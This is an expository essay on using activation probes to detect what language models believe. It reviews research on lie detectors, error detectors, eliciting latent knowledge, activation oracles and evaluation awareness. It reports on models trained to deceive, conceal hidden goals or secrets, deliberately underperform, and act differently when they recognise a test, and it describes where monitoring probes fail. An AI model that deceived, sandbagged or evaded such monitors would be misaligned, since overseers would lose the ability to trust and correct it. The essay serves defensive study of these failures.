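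Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide that question in two. They first ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and argue that models do on all the leading theories of representation they consider. One example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also require that such states help cause what the system does, which interventions test.

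They then ask whether models have stable dispositions to act, as nearly every theory of belief requires, and consider the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals. Role-play makes this hard to judge. A model playing Darwin may defend the existence of the aether, then deny it a moment later under another prompt, which looks like a lack of any stable disposition. But the model may also be pursuing one goal throughout, to play whatever part the prompt assigns, and drawing on the same beliefs about physics and Darwin each time.

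## Which notion fits which job, and what a probe result certifies

Anyone using a probe has to decide what it is for, because a lie detector and an error detector should give different verdicts on the same sentence. They don't have to settle whether language models have stable beliefs in general. The table matches four jobs with the notions of belief they need. A positive reading is a warning in the first two rows and a high score in the other two.

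| Job | Notion required | Axioms that matter | Test that the probe has the right target | What a positive reading licenses | What a negative reading licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching lies | Belief at the moment of speaking | Consistency | Statements on which the model's belief and the facts differ | Suspicion, depending on how common lies are | A lie of the tested kinds is less likely, but the statement may still be false |
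| Catching errors | Knowledge, approximated by correctness | Factivity, as an ideal | New questions that the model gets wrong with confidence | Someone should check the answer | The answer is right about as often as similar answers in the test |
| Recovering latent knowledge | Commitment, plus outside evidence that it is true | Consistency and distribution, as checks | Questions on which people are wrong and the model is right | The model represents the answer as true | Very little, since the model may lack the answer or the probe may miss it |
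| Finding out what a model assumes about its situation | Belief in the current context | Consistency, without opinionatedness | Prompts for which researchers know what the model assumes | The model is treating its situation this way now | The model may assume the opposite or have no view |

Training a model against a probe weakens what the probe's readings show, as Sutradhar and Roger warn about their own measure of belief.

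### Catching lies

A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes when it says it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call a reply a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement s and

Bel_M(¬s | C)

where M is the model and C is everything in its context before the reply. This is the operator B with the context written out. The facts play no part, so a knowing falsehood can happen to be true. Consistency matters because a model that believed both s and ¬s would be lying whichever one it asserted.

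To label examples, researchers need evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds:

- The context contains clear evidence, such as the result of a search.
- The model gives a different answer once a small change to the prompt removes the pressure to lie.
- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing the fact.

The common practice of comparing answers under two prompts assumes that the model's belief stays the same under both. In one kind of lie in the Liars' Bench data that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses, the model claims the opposite of an established self-description. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar experiment in which a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept to this so firmly that the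 paper concludes its belief about itself had changed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the paper is right, "I am Qwen" was an honest statement, and a lie detector that flagged it would be wrong.

Published error rates vary widely. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on activations produced under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method averages a probe's scores over a whole reply, but the code set the alarm threshold using the scores of single tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on a test of role-played deception.

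Cooney and colleagues then tested detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One model treated every user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. To verify that the models held such beliefs, they kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the belief, and gave some of the models new tasks that depended on it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

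| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Apollo Research | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Part of the Apollo-style probe's fall comes from its threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations and no longer separated lies from honest replies. The probe still usually scored lies higher, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

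A lie detector doesn't need the introspection axioms, but a probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" partly relies on them, because its result depends on what the model believes about its own statement. This dependence is a risk with models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which answered "yes" to questions such as "Do you have a hidden objective?" although nobody had trained it to have one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with 163,016 training transcripts and probes that read many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. A much simpler measure, the models' own probabilities for the two possible replies to "Did you respond truthfully?",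 had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe revealed little beyond the output probabilities on this test.

The eighth model shows why the context belongs in the definition. When its prompt described the user as a business customer, it steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with other customers. At a threshold giving 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to other customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona it adopts with other customers "believes" it has no hidden goal.

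They explain the poor result on mathematics similarly, arguing that the model may not believe it has the goal until an example reminds it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows why a negative reading is hard to interpret. If every low score counts as evidence that the belief is absent, no result could show that the probe had missed a belief.

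### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest statements, and 1% of statements are lies. Out of 10,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

About five alarms in six are false. A negative reading is more informative. Only 5 of the 9,410 statements that the probe passes are lies, so a negative reading lowers the probability of a lie from 1% to about 0.05%. This assumes that the lies resemble those in the test. The probe could catch a much smaller share of lies from a model trained to lie in a new way.

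A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the false-alarm rate is low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The table applies the same calculation to the published results, treating all rates as if they were per statement.

| Test | Lies caught | False alarms | Real alarms if 1% of statements are lies |
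|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played deception, corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | 43% |
| Denials to business customers | 94% | 2% | 32% |
| Falsified agent reports, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 22% |
| Falsified agent reports, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 16% |

The stricter threshold makes the agent probe's alarms less reliable, because it loses two-thirds of the real cases but removes only half of the false alarms. The probe also could not have measured the agent's belief, because the agent was a Gemini model and the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The probe could detect only what GLM represented about the text. That may be enough to find falsified reports, but it would not help detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

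### When a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe contradicts a model's answer, people can easily take this as evidence that the model lied. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability each model gave an answer with a linear probe's score, and sorted the disagreements into three classes.

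- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe are each better on different questions.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

They put "deception" in quotation marks because such a disagreement doesn't show intent to mislead. These disagreements were rare on two of the three datasets. They were more common on the third, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, but so were probe errors.

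Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the probe gives it 0.45. They disagree at a cut-off of 0.5, but the probe's probability is so close to even that it shows no hidden belief for the model to contradict. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. These models are old and weak, so the proportions may not hold today, but the explanations other than lying still apply. Before calling a disagreement a lie, researchers should check that the probe is confident and that it measures belief.

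### Catching errors

Detecting sincere mistakes requires a different probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a probe calibrated on answers such as "Yes, I am being honest". It measures whether the model believes it is being honest, so it would pass a model that sincerely believed something false or harmful. More generally, if a model always says what it believes, a perfect belief probe will classify every answer it gives as believed, including the wrong ones.

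Using belief as a guide to the facts also adds the model's errors to the probe's. Suppose a probe matches the model's belief on 95% of statements, the model's beliefs are right 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The probe's verdict is true if both are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77

So 77% of the verdicts are true. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. It is 85% if the probe misreads only false beliefs, because each misreading then produces a true verdict.

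Training a probe on factual labels can pull it away from what the model believes, because the probe is rewarded for disagreeing with the model where the model is wrong. This helps it catch the model's errors but makes it worse at catching lies. Agreement with the facts is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing between two lie detectors.

Knowledge is the ideal notion for catching errors because it is factive. No reading of activations can guarantee truth, so in practice the target is the probability that an answer is correct. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to evaluate such a score, calibration and selective prediction. Selective prediction measures how much accuracy improves when the lowest-scoring answers are discarded. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 12 of its 20 mistakes are among the 20 answers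 with the lowest scores. Withholding those 20 answers leaves 72 right out of 80, which raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. A constant score, however well calibrated, gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold.

The survey defines an honest model as one that knows what it knows and expresses this faithfully. On this definition, a sincerely overconfident model counts as dishonest. The definition may be useful for building reliable assistants, but it counts both poor self-knowledge and unfaithful expression as dishonesty, and these two failures call for different probes.

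A high score from an error detector justifies relying on an answer only to the extent that high-scoring answers to similar questions were correct. Even then, the answer might be right by luck.

### Recovering what people cannot check

In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system could represent the theft internally while the people still see a diamond. The problem is to build a "reporter", a program that reads the system's internal state and reports whether the diamond is still there.

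The relevant notion is commitment, because the system may not yet have worked out an answer it could derive. A probe detects only what is active when the system processes the question. To count as knowledge, the answer must also be true, and evidence for that has to come from outside the probe, such as the system's record on similar questions that people could check.

People can train a reporter only on cases they can label. They label "the diamond is in the vault" as true when they believe, after looking carefully, that it is. Two different reporters would match these labels perfectly. One, which the Alignment Research Center called the direct translator, translates what the system represents about the vault. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person looking at the camera would believe.

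Most checks don't distinguish these reporters, because they agree on every new case that people judge correctly. The human simulator also passes consistency tests, as did the probes that Farquhar and colleagues found predicting a character's opinions. It can satisfy the distribution axiom to the extent that people follow the implications of their beliefs. It may even pass an intervention test, because a system that predicts how people will react needs to represent what they believe.

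This is the same perfect aliasing as in Jayabahu's game, where the remedy was to add examples on which the two labels differ. In the vault, the labels differ when people are fooled, so nobody knows which labels need correcting.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler version with known answers. They fine-tuned 96 models, using eight base models and 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

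They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In training, the labels matched both the correct answer and the answer that the model was about to give. With Bob these differed, so the test showed which one each probe had learned. They measured success by

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of true and false answers, recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The middle layers gave the most dependable results, and contrast-consistent search recovered 54%.

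The results show that a probe can keep tracking the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They do not rule out a human simulator, a probe that tracks what people believe. People know the answers to these questions, so such a probe would agree with Alice everywhere and get a perfect score. A harder test would need questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but the researchers know the answers to.

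Models trained to keep secrets come closer to this. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. A person who saw only the prompt couldn't know the secret, so a method that recovers it does more than report what such a person would believe. Their most effective methods worked by writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model complete it, without reading activations. This often revealed the secret. But these secrets are simple facts that the researchers chose, whereas the original problem concerns things that nobody outside the model has worked out.

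### Tools that turn activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this statement true?". At an early layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

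h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Its training set of about a million examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting the words around an activation.

In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. The secret wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle must have recovered some information about it from the activations. Still, it was wrong about four times out of five, so a single answer would be weak evidence.

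An oracle has the same aliasing problem as a probe, because people's labels determined the correct answers to "Is this statement true?" during its training. The oracle has also learned facts of its own, so its answers may reflect its own beliefs rather than those of the model being studied. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from an activation and then answer from the text alone. Given an activation for "Toronto is in Canada", it could recover the sentence and answer "true" because the oracle itself believes that Toronto is in Canada.

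Implanting a false fact could help show whether an oracle is reporting the model's belief or its own. Researchers could train the model under study, but not the oracle, to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. If the model then treats the claim as true but the oracle answers "false", the oracle is probably reporting its own view. An answer of "true" would be better evidence of the model's belief, provided that the oracle still answered "false" when given activations from the model before this training.

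### What a model assumes about its situation

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so researchers want to know whether it believes someone is testing it. This belief may be false, since a model can mistake a real user for a tester, and it can change from one prompt to the next. The model may also have no view on whether it is being tested, so a probe for this belief should not assume opinionatedness.

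Asking a model whether it believed it was being tested is an unreliable way to find out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked who was likely to have written prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the question itself may have made the model consider whether the prompts were tests. Under the earlier distinction, the model may have been committed to "this is a test", because it could work that out, without actively believing it when it first answered the prompt.

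Counting what a model mentions unprompted has the opposite weakness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. From these remarks alone, the newer model would have seemed to recognise fewer tests.

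Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a known answer for each prompt by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 artificial documents about a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol in its answers but not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. All these tools came from the original model, so they had not learned what the symbol meant, and none predicted it reliably.

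The label may partly explain the failure. When the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, which suggests that the symbol is linked to the idea of evaluation. But in a set of agent scenarios, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model was told that it was being evaluated. A missing symbol is therefore poor evidence that the model thought it was in ordinary use, and a probe that read the belief correctly would still have failed to predict the symbol in those cases.
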